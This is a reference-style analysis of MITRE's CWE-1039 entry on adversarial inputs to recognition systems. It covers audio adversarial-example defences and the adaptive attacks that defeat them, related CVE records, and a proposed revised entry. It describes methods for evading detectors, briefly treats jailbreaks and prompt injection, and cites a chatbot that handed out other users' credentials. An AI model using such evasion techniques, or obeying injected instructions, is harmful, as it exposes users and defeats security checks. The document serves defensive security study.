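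The type of sensor makes little difference to where the fault lies. The table includes lidar cases with a faulty sensor, a faulty model and both, while the altered cone and the altered ECG file exploit the same kind of error in very different data. Not every attack needs a physical channel, since an attacker can change an ECG file without going near a sensor. In each misrecognition, the decision rule either accepts inputs that the reported object or condition would not produce, or misses an object or condition that is plainly in the data. The rule is learned in most of these cases, but the hidden car on the radar suggests that it need not be. "Image or audio" is therefore too short a list for CWE-1039, but a list of sensors would be a poor replacement because it would also cover false step counts and wrong positions that involve no misrecognition.

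## Can the flaw be prevented or detected?

A CWE entry describes a mistake, which implies that a developer could have avoided it. CERT/CC's version of the algorithm view suggests that nobody can avoid this one, because an attacker can always fool a trained classifier. If so, CWE-1039 classes as a mistake the failure to "properly detect or handle" inputs that no known method handles. But if some defence works, an entry can describe the mistake as leaving out that defence. MITRE lists seven mitigations in CWE-1039, and the evidence from audio supports only parts of the list.

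Many defences look good at first because adversarial examples are fragile. A little random noise stopped Carlini and Wagner's recordings from working, so almost any processing of the sound will defeat an attacker who did not expect it. A fairer test is an adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows the defence and accounts for it when searching for a perturbation, much as over-the-air attackers account for room echoes.

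### The mitigations in CWE-1039

In adversarial training, developers attack their own model while they train it and teach it to answer correctly anyway. They look for the parameters θ that solve

min<sub>θ</sub> E[ max<sub>‖δ‖≤ε</sub> L(f(θ, x + δ), y) ].

Adversarial training searches for the most damaging perturbation up to size ε, then adjusts the model to reduce the damage. *Defending against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports that researchers regard this as the most effective defence, but that the model stays vulnerable to kinds of adversarial example that were not in its training. The method also needs much more computation than ordinary training. If the search takes ten steps, each model update needs about eleven gradient calculations instead of one. *DistriBlock* (Pizarro, Kolossa and Fischer, 2023) says the method has major limitations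 on the large, complex datasets common in speech research and can lower accuracy on ordinary recordings. Choosing ε is also difficult, because a model trained to ignore changes as large as those in the CommanderSong clips made to be played aloud might also ignore real speech over music.

MITRE gives little evidence for pruning, which removes the less important parameters from a network. It says pruned models have resisted altered data, but none of the eight works its entry cites is about pruning. MITRE also recommends compression in general, yet a simple one-step attack caused many errors in Distil-Whisper, a compressed model. It also lists "model hardening", which mostly restates the goal of making a model less sensitive to small changes.

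An ensemble runs several models and takes a majority vote. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues attacked an ensemble of three image classifiers, two of which stored their numbers at very low precision. They averaged the three models' probabilities and followed the gradient of the average. Accuracy fell to 1.5%, although the ensemble's developers had reported 13.5% against perturbations three times as large. Ensembles may work better for speech, where targeted examples seldom transfer between some recognisers. But ZQ-Attack searches for perturbations that fool several speech recognisers at once, and an attacker who knows every member of an ensemble could do the same.

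Making a product's outputs less detailed, for example by hiding scores, helps against attackers who learn from its answers. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2023) estimate in *A Practical Survey on Emerging Threats from AI-driven Voice Attacks* that an attacker needs at least 1,000 queries to approximate a gradient accurately, and note that Siri and Samsung's Bixby offer no programming interface for sending them. In their tests, commercial assistants resisted known attacks better than the research literature suggests. However, hiding scores does not stop an attacker who works on a substitute model, and ZQ-Attack sends no queries to the product.

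MITRE should remove defensive distillation from the list. In this method, developers train one network and then a second to reproduce its probabilities, which leaves an attacker with almost no gradient to follow. Carlini and Wagner defeated it on image classifiers in 2017 by using the network's raw scores instead of its final probabilities. Version 5.0 still recommends it nine years later. The entry also groups it with defences that developers can apply "before input data reaches the algorithm", but distillation changes how they train the model.

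### Half a clip, half a transcript

The list also includes input transformations, which alter the sound slightly before the recogniser receives it. In *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2018) tried rounding the samples, halving the sampling rate and smoothing. After these changes, at most 8% of the CommanderSong clips they tested still produced their commands. But when they included the transformation in Carlini and Wagner's search, between 90% and 100% of attacks succeeded. The perturbations were louder, going from 36 dB below the clip to 21 dB below it for the lower sampling rate and 11 dB below it for rounding.

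Yang and colleagues therefore proposed a detector that relies on the order of speech. The product transcribes the whole clip and then just the first half, and checks whether the short transcript matches the start of the long one. For a genuine clip, the recogniser returned "then good bye said the rats and they went home", and the first half gave "then good bye said the raps". For an adversarial clip, it returned "this is an adversarial example", but the first half gave "thes on adequate" because the perturbation worked only when the clip was whole.

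The half-clip test had an AUC of 0.93 to 0.94 on two collections of speech. AUC is the probability that a detector rates a random adversarial clip as more suspicious than a random genuine one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The evaluation left out one-second commands, in which one part of the sound does little to predict the next. The result may therefore not hold for a command like "unlock the front door", which is hardly longer.

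The researchers' own adaptive attacks on the detector mostly failed. Attacking only the first half of the clip worked 2% of the time, and joining two separately attacked halves never worked. A search that targeted the half and the whole clip together lowered the detector's AUC to 0.61 if the attacker knew where the detector would cut the clip. When the detector cut at a random point, the AUC stayed between roughly 0.8 and 0.9.

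Tramèr and colleagues doubted these results because the attacks sometimes failed even with no limit on the perturbation. An attacker who may change a recording without limit should always succeed eventually, so the search itself was probably at fault. They minimised

L(f(x′), t) + L(f(x′<sub>pre</sub>), t<sub>pre</sub>),

where x′ is the altered clip, t the attacker's sentence, and x′<sub>pre</sub> and t<sub>pre</sub> their opening parts. They did this for cuts at a quarter, a half and three quarters of the clip at once. The attack fooled both recogniser and detector every time. The median peak of the perturbation rose from 41 to 46 on the 16-bit scale, which is about 1 dB. The detector therefore costs an informed attacker almost nothing.

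### Transform and compare

Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues (2021), in *WaveGuard*, used transformations to detect attacks instead of trying to repair the sound. Their detector transcribes the original clip x and a transformed copy g(x), and raises an alarm if

d(C(x), C(g(x))) > τ,

where C is the recogniser and τ a threshold. The distance d is the number of single-character edits that turn one transcript into the other, divided by the length of the longer one. In one test, the recogniser transcribed an adversarial clip as "hey google" and its transformed copies as "this is no place for you", which the speaker had really said.

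Against targeted attacks that ignored the detector, the detector classified 95% to 100% of clips correctly with each of the five transformations. Hussain and colleagues then ran an adaptive attack, searching for a perturbation that made DeepSpeech transcribe both x and g(x) as the attacker's sentence. In the table, the Mel transformation reduces the sound to 80 frequency bands and rebuilds the sound from them. Linear predictive coding (LPC) describes the speaker's vocal tract with a few coefficients and rebuilds the speech from these and random noise.

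| Transformation | Average peak of the perturbation | Level relative to the clip | Detector's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81 | −45 dB | No detector |
| Filtering | 92 | −44 dB | 0.45 |
| Rounding to 6 bits | 215 | −37 dB | 0.11 |
| Lower sampling rate | 342 | −33 dB | 0.31 |
| Mel, peak limited to 500 | 500 | −29 dB | 0.97 |
| LPC, peak limited to 500 | 500 | −29 dB | 0.94 |
| Mel, peak limited to 4,000 | 2,461 | −15 dB | 0.48 |
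| LPC, peak limited to 4,000 | 2,167 | −17 dB | 0.21 |

An AUC below 0.5 means the altered clips gave more consistent transcripts than genuine speech. Mel and LPC lasted longest because they discard most sound that doesn't carry the words, so the attacker has to make changes that a listener would probably hear.

*Security and Privacy Problems in Voice Assistant Applications*, a 2023 survey, is too generous in calling these two "potent options" for blocking attacks. With the noise limited to a peak of 500, the attack on the Mel version made the untransformed clip transcribe as the attacker's sentence only 34% of the time, although a peak of 81 is enough when there is no detector. The search evidently did not reliably meet both goals, and a better one might need less noise. Audible noise does not always expose an attack either, since most listeners in the *Devil's Whisper* survey heard the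 noise but not the command.

*FraudWhistler* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to speaker recognition. It distorts a recording in six ways, for example by adding noise or echoes, and measures how much the speaker's similarity score changes. A classifier trained only on genuine speech then flags suspicious changes.

The reported accuracy of 98.7% includes as successes both attacks that FraudWhistler flagged and attacks that did not fool the speaker recogniser. FraudWhistler itself flagged between 86% and 94% of adversarial examples, depending on the task. With FraudWhistler, the system rejected or misidentified 6% to 7% of genuine recordings, compared with at most 0.3% without it.

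Wang and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack that included all six distortions. Its success rate rose to about 75% as they allowed louder perturbations, with a signal-to-noise ratio below 15 dB. They still give the detector's worst-case accuracy as 84%, because at that noise level 31 volunteers recognised the adversarial clips as often as FraudWhistler did. For louder perturbations, they rely on people to notice the noise. That is reasonable for a smart speaker in a busy kitchen, but not for a bank's automated phone line, where nobody listens to the calls.

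### Uncertainty as a warning

MITRE suggests passing a decision to a person or to simpler software when the model's confidence is abnormally high or low. Pizarro and colleagues built a detector of this kind for speech. At each moment, a recogniser gives every possible letter or word fragment i a probability p<sub>i</sub>. One measure of its uncertainty is the entropy,

H = −Σ<sub>i</sub> p<sub>i</sub> log p<sub>i</sub>,

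which is zero when one option has all the probability and highest when all options are equally likely. DistriBlock averages such measures over the clip and raises an alarm if the result would be unusual for genuine speech. The simplest version needs no adversarial examples for training.

This version classified 92% of clips correctly in tests with equal numbers of genuine and adversarial clips, using thresholds chosen to keep false alarms near 1%. It therefore missed about one targeted attack in six. It did much worse on untargeted attacks, where the same thresholds produced false alarms on nearly half of the genuine clips.

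Pizarro and colleagues also tested an adaptive attack, which was penalized whenever the uncertainty score differed from its average for genuine speech. The detector's accuracy fell to between 45% and 61%, close to guessing. The perturbations also became much louder, at 5 to 18 dB below the clip, compared with 31 to 54 dB below it for the ordinary attack. They then filtered out high frequencies and quiet noise, compared the transcripts from before and after filtering, and again classified 88% to 97% of clips correctly.

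The filter test also uses the transform-and-compare method, and this attack did not include the filter in its search. In the WaveGuard experiments, an attacker who did include a filter only had to raise the peak from 81 to 92. Passing both tests may be harder than passing either alone, but only an attack on the combination can establish that.

### Purification and a guarantee

A purifier tries to remove the perturbation before recognition. Wu and colleagues used a diffusion model, a network that learns to turn noise into realistic sound in small steps. Their system, AudioPure, first adds noise z to the input:

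x<sub>t</sub> = √ᾱ · x + √(1 − ᾱ) · z.

The constant ᾱ lies between 0 and 1, and a value near 1 adds little noise. With ᾱ = 0.9999, the noise has a typical size of 0.01 on a scale where the loudest possible sample is 1. A perturbation 31 dB below a clip that peaks at 0.3 never exceeds 0.0085, so the noise largely covers it. The diffusion model then removes the noise and, ideally, the perturbation.

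Wu and colleagues tested AudioPure on recognising short spoken commands. Their adaptive attack calculated the gradient through the whole purification process and averaged over its randomness, but AudioPure still classified up to 20% more attacked clips correctly than existing methods. This is better evidence than most detectors have, but choosing among a few commands is much easier than transcribing a sentence. Caution is also warranted because *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) reports that attackers have broken diffusion purifiers for images by following the gradient through every denoising step.

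The denoising step may add little protection. Bai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification*, found that adding noise without removing it protected a speaker recogniser almost as well as the full AudioPure process. They then trained a small network to choose the noise for each recording, which takes 1.4% of the recording's duration, and report that this also improves robustness under adaptive attacks. The FraudWhistler experiments point the same way, since under adaptive attack added noise kept most of its ability to detect adversarial examples, while smoothing lost all of it.

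*Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) describes another purifier, which protects software that detects synthetic voices. Its adaptive test used an approximate gradient because the exact one takes too much computation. An attacker with more computing power could use a more accurate gradient, so success in this test provides only limited reassurance.

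Randomised smoothing offers a mathematical guarantee instead. The product adds random noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the input, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. If that answer has probability p, no perturbation with a total size ‖δ‖₂ below

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change it, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. No adaptive attack can succeed within this limit. (In practice the product estimates p by sampling, so a small chance of error remains.) Wu and colleagues combined smoothing with AudioPure and could guarantee the correct answer for over 5% more clips than earlier methods.

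The limit is small for audio. If p is 0.99, R = 2.33σ. A perturbation that changes each of 24,000 samples by ε has a total size of ε√24,000, or about 155ε, so the guarantee covers ε up to 0.015σ. The developer therefore has to add noise about 67 times as large as the largest per-sample change the guarantee covers.

The guarantee also excludes many attacks that matter in practice. Shifting a recording by a hundredth of a second hardly changes how it sounds but changes almost every sample, so ‖δ‖₂ may be far above R. An echo can have the same effect. If an attacker builds a noise from scratch, the guarantee only ensures that similar noises get the same answer, which may be "unlock". It also doesn't cover a command that reaches the microphone as ultrasound.

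### The cost of false alarms

Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1% of genuine commands, and a household gives its voice assistant 50 commands a day. The detector would then raise one false alarm every two days (50 × 0.01 = 0.5 a day). With FraudWhistler's error rate of at least 6% on genuine speech, it would raise about three a day.

Real attacks are so rare that nearly every alarm would be false. If the household is attacked once a year and the detector catches 90% of such attacks, it would raise about 182 false alarms and 0.9 true ones a year, so fewer than one alarm in 200 would be real. People would probably start to ignore the alarms or switch the detector off.

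To limit false alarms to one a year, the detector could wrongly flag only one command in 18,250, or 0.0055%. Hussain and colleagues recognise that a household product needs an extremely low rate, and report that WaveGuard caught most targeted attacks with no false alarms. But they tested only 100 genuine clips, and a detector that wrongly flags nearly 3% of genuine clips would still raise no false alarms in about one such test in 20. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.0055% would require testing about 55,000 genuine commands without a false alarm.

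A designer can reduce false alarms by running the detector only on risky commands. If two of the 50 daily commands open a door or spend money, a 1% false alarm rate produces one false alarm every 50 days. If the product asks for a PIN instead of refusing the command, each false alarm delays the owner by a few seconds.

### Measures outside the recogniser

A PIN protects the door even if the attacker fully controls the transcript, because the attacker still has to know the digits. Three random guesses at a four-digit PIN have a 0.03% chance of success. The limit on attempts is essential, but the smart lock in the laser tests had none. A visitor can overhear a spoken PIN, so entering it on a keypad or phone is safer.

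Spoken confirmation is weaker than a tap on the owner's phone because the tap does not pass through the microphone. If the assistant asks "Unlock the front door?" and waits for "yes", people at home may notice and stop it. When the house is empty, the attacker's recording can include the "yes". Asking for a random word would defeat a single prepared recording, but an attacker who hears the question could generate an answer.

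The simplest measure is to limit what voice alone can do. A product might let anyone lock the door by voice but not unlock it, or let anyone order groceries up to a small amount. Such limits can make the product less accessible. As Hussain and colleagues point out, voice control helps people with visual or physical impairments, and some of them cannot easily use a keypad. For these users, a lock could instead check that the owner's phone or watch is nearby.

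Cross-checking sensors works when one attack is unlikely to affect them all. For example, comparing a smart speaker's microphones might expose a laser aimed at one of them. But combining different kinds of sensors is not always enough, since one altered traffic cone misled both the camera and the lidar of a simulated car.

Liveness detection checks whether a sound comes from a living person or a loudspeaker, so it could stop both an adversarial song and an ordinary recording of the command. But the check is often a learned classifier itself, and *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (Kamel, Sood and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks on such detectors as well as on the voice recogniser. Researchers have also fooled voice recognition without machine learning, by speaking through a plastic pipe. The survey describes voice as increasingly one of several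 factors in authentication, which is safer than relying on voice alone.

### Does an unavoidable error leave an avoidable mistake?

Defenders of a CWE entry can concede that every recogniser will sometimes be wrong. Nobody knows how to build a hard disk that never fails, but a company that keeps the only copy of its accounts on one disk has still made a mistake. Similarly, even if some transcripts will always be wrong, a developer can limit the actions that a wrong transcript can trigger.

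A reviewer can therefore test a design by assuming that the recogniser outputs whatever would most help an attacker, then following what the product does next. The design is at fault if a lock opens, but there is probably no serious problem if the product asks for a PIN or only turns on a light. A photo album that files a cat under "dogs" would also pass. The reviewer can apply this test before anyone has built an attack and without knowing how often attacks succeed.

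The voice-controlled lock is a poor example for CWE-1039, however. It would fail the review even with a perfect recogniser, because its main fault is missing authentication, which CWE covers elsewhere. A lock that opens only for its owner's voice is a better example. It has authentication, but relies on a single recogniser, so one wrong answer can open it for someone else. An entry for recognisers is useful here because a reviewer who checked only for authentication would have passed the lock.

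The argument is less successful for a self-driving car, which cannot ask for confirmation, such as a PIN, before it responds to each road sign. Its designer can add a map of known Stop signs and a second type of sensor, but the map may be out of date and an attacker may mislead both sensors. If the car braked whenever these sources disagreed, it would sometimes brake unnecessarily. A manufacturer could use every available method and still sell a car that an attacker can fool.

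For such products, "properly" in MITRE's description can only mean as well as current methods allow. Otherwise every car that relies on a learned recogniser has the weakness, and the entry can't be used to tell a careful manufacturer from a careless one. On this reading, what counts as a mistake changes as research advances. Relying on the half-clip test was defensible in 2019, but relying on it alone has been a mistake since Tramèr and colleagues published their attack in 2020.

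## Where sensory input ends and ordinary data begins

CWE-1039 started as an entry about speech and images. It now also mentions chatbots and cyber defence products, and one vendor has used it for a fault in software that reads network messages. To keep its scope from broadening further, MITRE could limit it to certain media, to sensors, to learned models, or to inputs that have no specification defining their correct interpretation. The last limit works best, although it would include some computer files along with speech.

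### How chatbots came in

MITRE published the entry in March 2018, in version 3.1 of the catalogue. Over the next seven years it changed only the references, the links to other entries, the platforms and the advice to analysts, and left the description as it was. In version 4.14, released in February 2024, the entry still named only speech and image recognition as targets, and two of its five references were papers on audio. It also advised analysts to check its child entries for a better fit, although it had none.

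MITRE's *News & Events* (2025) announced "major updates" to CWE-1039 in version 4.17, released on 3 April 2025. The release gave the entry its present title and added "automated cyber defense" and an item for chatbots, large language models and generative AI to its list of targets. MITRE also added the example of an attacker who writes elaborate prompts to "jailbreak" a chatbot, and called this prompt injection. But "jailbreak" usually means getting a model to break its own safety rules, while "prompt injection" usually means getting it to follow instructions that an attacker has put into the text it processes.

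In version 5.0, MITRE dropped the sentence that equated the two. It also made the road sign and the chatbot suffix the entry's worked examples, and added three references, one on attacking image classifiers and two on jailbreaking language models. Two of the entry's eight references are now about audio, and neither worked example is. The entry still includes prompt injection as a way to expose private data.

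The one-sentence description is identical in versions 4.14, 4.20 and 5.0. The entry has grown only through the lists and examples around it, and the description does little to limit these additions because "complex data inputs" is undefined. "Automated cyber defense" is also undefined, and could mean a spam filter, a virus scanner or a firewall.

### Three records in eight years

A public database shows six listings under MITRE's CWE-1039, but three are GitHub's copies of the others, which leaves three CVE records. A second database also listed three under that entry in July 2026. By comparison, GCVE's *CWE-20* lists 18,091 vulnerabilities under the entry on improper input validation, though that total may also include copies.

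The Windows Hello record, CVE-2025-26644, fits the entry best. An attacker at the computer could pass as someone else, and Microsoft fixed the flaw with updates to Windows 10, Windows 11 and two server versions. Microsoft rated the severity 5.1 out of 10, partly because the attack is difficult. The record's description is little more than the old title of CWE-1039 with the product's name added. In it, Microsoft does not specify whether the flaw concerned faces or fingerprints, or what the attacker had to alter, so other developers can learn almost nothing from it.

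CVE-2025-3578 concerns the chatbot in AiDex versions before 1.7, which a malicious user could prompt to list other people's credentials and create or change accounts. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rated this 9.3 out of 10. It published the record twelve days after CWE version 4.17 came out and used the entry's new title, so that version's mention of chatbots may well have prompted INCIBE to choose the entry. Nothing in the record suggests that the chatbot misinterpreted the prompts. It apparently recognized a request for credentials and complied. More likely, the developer gave the chatbot access to the accounts without checking what each user was allowed to do, which CWE covers under CWE-862, Missing Authorization.

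The third record, CVE-2023-20071, concerns Snort, a program that inspects network traffic for attacks, rather than a chatbot or sensor. Several Cisco products include Snort. A flaw in its handling of FTP, an old file-transfer protocol, let an attacker use specially written FTP traffic to bypass inspection and deliver a malicious file. Cisco chose CWE-1039 for the record in November 2023, when MITRE's text for that entry named only speech and image recognition.

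An FTP message is ordinary data, because a published standard fixes what each command means and the receiving server acts on that meaning. The choice of CWE-1039 is still understandable, since Snort is automated, it recognises things, and attackers write inputs to deceive it. If an inspection program takes a command to end at a certain character while the server reads on, the program misses part of the command. Its programmer can find the error by comparing the two programs and correct it permanently. If CWE-1039 covered such errors, it would cover any program that checks input incorrectly. Cisco's record does not describe the exact error, but if it was of this kind, CWE-436, which covers conflicts between two products' interpretations of an input, would have been a better choice.

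Three records are too few to estimate how often analysts misuse the entry, but they show two ways an unsuitable flaw can seem to qualify. The AiDex flaw matches an item on MITRE's list, and the Cisco flaw seems to fit because "complex" can mean almost anything.

### The neighbouring entries

#### Input validation

MITRE's CWE-20 covers products that fail to check whether an input has the properties they need to process it safely. MITRE uses "validation" to mean only checking an input, without changing it. For instance, a program that expects a colour should accept "red" and reject "boat", even though both contain only ordinary letters.

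An adversarial song passes every check of this kind because it has a valid file format, a permitted length and the right number of samples a second. MITRE describes a similar problem with text. The surname O'Reilly is valid, but a program that pastes it into a database query may treat the apostrophe as the end of the name. Deleting the apostrophe would record the wrong name, so the program has to "escape" it, which means marking it as part of the text. Nobody knows how to do the same for a recording, by rewriting it so that every word stays the same and every perturbation loses its effect, though purifiers attempt something close to it.

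CWE-20 also shows the risk of making an entry too general. MITRE discourages its use in CVE records and says it is useless for studying trends and frequently causes confusion. The entry also includes checks on what an input "appears to be" and on who sent it. Read broadly, it would cover every attack in which a command hidden in a song operates a voice-controlled lock.

One of MITRE's remedies in CWE-20 is language-theoretic security, in which developers define the valid inputs in a formal grammar and build what advocates of the approach call "recognizers" for that grammar. These programs are recognisers in a much stricter sense than speech recognisers are, because the grammar determines in advance whether each input is valid.

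#### Type conversion

In a note in CWE-1039, MITRE suggests that the entry might belong beside type conversion. In one *CWE-704* example, a program stores −1 in a variable that cannot hold negative numbers, and on a 32-bit system the result is 4,294,967,295. A recogniser also converts one kind of data into another, such as sound into text, and an attacker can make the result wrong.

The resemblance is superficial, because the programming language's rules determine exactly what happens to −1, and a programmer can look them up. In version 5.0, CWE-704 now sits under CWE-1474, "Non-Equivalent Data Transformation", so the suggested sibling of CWE-704 would sit there too. That title suits a transcript reasonably well, since a transcript should preserve the speaker's words, but it suits a malware detector badly, because the answer "harmless" was never meant to be equivalent to the file.

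#### Prompts

MITRE's CWE-1427 covers products that build language model prompts in which the model cannot distinguish a user's text from the developer's instructions. MITRE published it as a base entry under command injection in November 2024, five months before adding chatbots to CWE-1039.

Its first example is a program that asks a chatbot to explain the difference between two CWE entries. An attacker types an entry number followed by an order to write a poem about parrots, and the chatbot does both. The fix is a few lines of code that accept only "CWE-" followed by digits. This works because the program needs only entry numbers from the user, so its developer can specify every valid input. A general-purpose chatbot cannot restrict its input this way.

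MITRE warns that jailbreaking may have a different root cause and need a different entry. That may explain why the jailbreaking example is in CWE-1039, but it fits there only for some products. It fits if a chatbot has a filter that labels each message "harmful" or "harmless" and a string of odd characters makes the filter choose the wrong label, because the filter has then misrecognised the message. If the model has no such filter and just continues the text, it is hard to identify a concept that it misrecognised.

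#### Physical conditions

The nearest entry for signal injection is MITRE's *CWE-1384*, which covers products that mishandle physical conditions, whether natural or artificial. MITRE lists lasers, infrared light and electromagnetic interference among the conditions, so a laser aimed at a microphone fits well. Sound and ultrasound are not on the list, but the description is broad enough to include both. The entry's five child entries concern faults in electronics, such as power supply glitches and overheating, and none is about sensors.

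MITRE recommends shielding, independent components that detect abnormal conditions, and a clear requirement for what the product does outside its limits. These measures make sense for a voice-controlled lock or a lidar, but none would help against an adversarial song, because a microphone that picks up a song is operating under normal conditions.

Analysts already use CWE-1384 for misplaced trust in a signal. One record in GCVE's database describes a motorcycle that requires a PIN. A control unit signals a shutdown by lowering the voltage on a pair of wires, but the receiving unit cannot distinguish that signal from a cut wire, so a thief who interrupts the wires can ride away without the PIN. The record lists three CWE entries, including CWE-1384. A record of an attack that exploits both a sensor and a recogniser could likewise list an entry for each mistake.

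### Naming the mistake instead of the attack

MITRE knows that this part of the catalogue is unsettled. In April 2026 it published *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products*, a selection of 17 entries. Thirteen are general software weaknesses, such as missing authorisation, and only four are specific to AI. Of those four, CWE-1039 is a class-level entry, and the other three are base-level entries about language models or generative AI.

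In a note on research gaps, MITRE says that attacks on AI are hard to tell from the weaknesses behind them, partly because much of the latest research has studied either the attacks or the design of AI systems. Its AI working group has discussed the problem many times. MITRE adds that many reported AI vulnerabilities come from weaknesses found in most kinds of software, which seems to be true of AiDex.

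The title and description of CWE-1039 mostly describe what an attacker does. MITRE handled this better in CWE-1427. Its title describes the developer's failure to keep two kinds of text apart, and the entry lists "prompt injection" only as an alternative, attack-oriented term.

MITRE also doubts that the distinction between "control" (the program's instructions) and "data" (what the program processes) is as deep as many AI researchers think. This doubt is a good reason not to define CWE-1039 by the presence of a learned model, but it doesn't provide another boundary. An SQL injection and a misheard command are both insecure behaviour caused by data, so some further difference has to separate them.

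### Four boundaries, eight cases

A sound file shows where the difference between sensory input and ordinary data might lie. Its header includes the number of samples per second. If a program misreads this number, a programmer can prove the error by checking the file format's specification. The rest of the file holds the samples, and no document specifies which of them amount to "unlock the front door".

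Write f(x) for the program's reading of an input x. For the header, a specification S gives the correct reading, and the program is wrong wherever

f(x) ≠ S(x).

A tester can calculate S(x) for any x and, with enough care, make f agree with it everywhere. For the words, the program is wrong wherever

f(x) ≠ h(x),

where h(x) is what people would hear. A tester can ask listeners about a few thousand recordings but cannot calculate h for the rest. Any program that tried to calculate it would be another speech recogniser, with errors of its own.

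The table applies this boundary and three others to eight cases. At this stage, each boundary depends only on the input and the software, not on whether the recogniser made a mistake. The false car consists of a few scattered points with the road visible through them, because detecting a car from a complete car shape would not show an error in the recogniser. The prompt, typed or spoken, tells a chatbot to ignore its developer's instructions.

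| Case | Images and audio | Data from a sensor | Learned model | No specification | Entry that suits the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech with a perturbation | In | In, if a microphone recorded it | In | In | CWE-1039 |
| Command sent by ultrasound | In | In | In | In | CWE-1384 |
| Sparse false car in lidar data | Out | In | In | In | CWE-1039 and CWE-1384 |
| Malicious file that a learned detector passes | Out | Out | In | In | CWE-1039 |
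| Typed prompt | Out | Out | In | In | CWE-1427 |
| Spoken prompt | In | In | In | In | CWE-1427 |
| FTP message that an inspector misreads | Out | Out | Out | Out | CWE-436 |
| SQL string typed into a search box | Out | Out | Out | Out | CWE-89, SQL injection |

A list of media is the easiest boundary to apply, but it classifies the two prompts differently even though the chatbot makes the same mistake with both. It also leaves out lidar. MITRE could extend the list, but would have to do so for every new sensor, and the longer list would still cover the ultrasonic command. It would also cover a phone that reads a printed QR code correctly and then opens a malicious link without asking, because the code is an image.

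Limiting the entry to sensor data solves the lidar problem but creates a worse one. The entry would cover an adversarial song played to a microphone, but not the same song made entirely on a computer and uploaded as a file, because the file never passed through a sensor. The recogniser and its error are identical in both cases. An altered electrocardiogram file raises the same problem. The entry would also cover false step counts and wrong positions.

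The learned-model boundary handles all of these files consistently, but it depends on how the developer built the software, which may have little to do with the mistake. It excludes the radar whose hand-written rule misses a car that is plainly in its data. If Cisco replaced Snort's FTP code with a neural network that misread the same message, the boundary would then include that case. The sensible repair would still be to write a program that follows the FTP standard, and advice about adversarial training would only distract the developer.

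Neither change matters under the fourth boundary. It excludes the FTP message whether the inspector is learned or hand-written, because the standard fixes the message's meaning either way. It includes the radar, because no specification lists every pattern of echoes that a car can produce. But it also includes the ultrasonic command and both prompts, so it needs a second condition, which the attacks on microphones already suggested: the recogniser's output must be wrong for the data it received. This condition excludes the ultrasonic command, because the transcript matches the recording. It also excludes the prompts, as long as the model interpreted the words correctly and only followed an instruction from the wrong person. The boundary still includes a perturbation that makes a speech language model detect an instruction that no listener can find in the recording.

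With both conditions, the fourth boundary agrees with the last column in every row. This agreement gives the boundary only limited support, because the column already contains a judgement about the malicious file. Someone who wants an entry for sensory input alone would classify that file elsewhere. They could argue that nobody sees or hears the file, and that the correct label depends on what the program does when it runs. An analyst can observe that by running the program, but can't check a spoken sentence the same way.

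The developer of a malware detector is in much the same position as the developer of a speech recogniser. The file format is fully specified, but no document defines every kind of malicious behaviour, and a program may behave well while someone watches it. The developer therefore has to rely on examples or rules of thumb, and an attacker can search for a file that the detector gets wrong. Reviewers of either system need to ask what happens if it gives the worst possible answer and whether any other safeguard would prevent the harm. For a catalogue of software weaknesses, these similarities matter more than whether the input began as sound.

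### What each view would choose

Supporters of the algorithm view locate the flaw in fitting a function to data, which leads them to the learned-model boundary. They would accept excluding the radar and would welcome including the loan model that reads only twelve numbers. They might object that the FTP network also belongs inside the boundary, because it would have the same fragile borders between answers as any other trained network. That is a reasonable point about the network, but it is less useful to the person who has to repair the product.

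The recognition view has two versions. The first follows MITRE's wording, which suggests a list of media starting with "image or audio". The second follows the reason behind that wording, that nobody can write a rule for what counts as a spoken command, and this supports the fourth boundary. Anyone who holds the view for that reason should be willing to drop the word "complex", since even a short input can lack a specification for how to read it.

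Supporters of the sensor view would probably want their cases kept out of CWE-1039. A new child of CWE-1384, for sensors that report signals absent from their surroundings, would suit those cases better. It would also give the voice assistant records a more informative label than their current placeholders.

None of the four boundaries satisfies the threat-model view, because none depends on a policy. Any of them that covers a door lock also covers a photo album that misfiles a picture of a cat. Supporters of the view could add a security condition to any of the boundaries, as MITRE did with CWE-697, which it limits to comparisons in a security-relevant context.

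### A draft entry

The wording below is this reference's proposal, not MITRE's text. It combines the fourth boundary with the conditions about wrong answers and about security.

| Field | Proposed wording |
|---|---|
| Title | Inadequate Detection or Handling of Adversarial Input in Automated Recognition Mechanism |
| Description | The product bases a security-relevant decision on a mechanism that recognises what an input represents, where no specification fixes the correct answer. It does not adequately prevent, detect or limit the effect of wrong answers that an attacker causes by modifying or constructing the input. |
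| Technical nuance | The mechanism may be learned or hand-written. The input may be sound, an image, other sensor data, a file or text. An answer counts as wrong only if it is wrong for the data that the mechanism received. Errors in reading a format, protocol or query language that has a specification belong under other entries. |
| Dimensions | Behavior-Type: Recognition. Behavior-Property: Inadequate. Resource-Type: Input without a specified interpretation. |

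The title drops "Perturbations" because attackers also build inputs from scratch. MITRE introduced the "Dimensions" field with version 5.0. According to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026), the field identifies the main aspects of a weakness, such as the behaviour or the resource involved. For CWE-1384, it lists "Handling" as the behaviour, "Improper" as its property and "Physical or Environmental Conditions" as a further item. CWE-1039 has no such table yet. To fill one in, MITRE would have to decide what kind of input the entry covers, which the phrase "complex data inputs" has let it avoid.

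The general entry would still be too abstract to help a developer much. Four base-level children, also proposals of this reference, name narrower mistakes.

| Proposed child | The mistake | How to look for it | A remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance on a Single Recognition Result | One answer from one recogniser is enough to open a door or approve a payment | Assume the worst possible answer and follow what the product does | A PIN, or a limit on what the answer can trigger |
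| Missing Consistency Check on a Recognised Object | The product accepts an object that the rest of its data contradicts | Give a lidar detector a few points with the road visible through them | A check for what hides the rest of the object |
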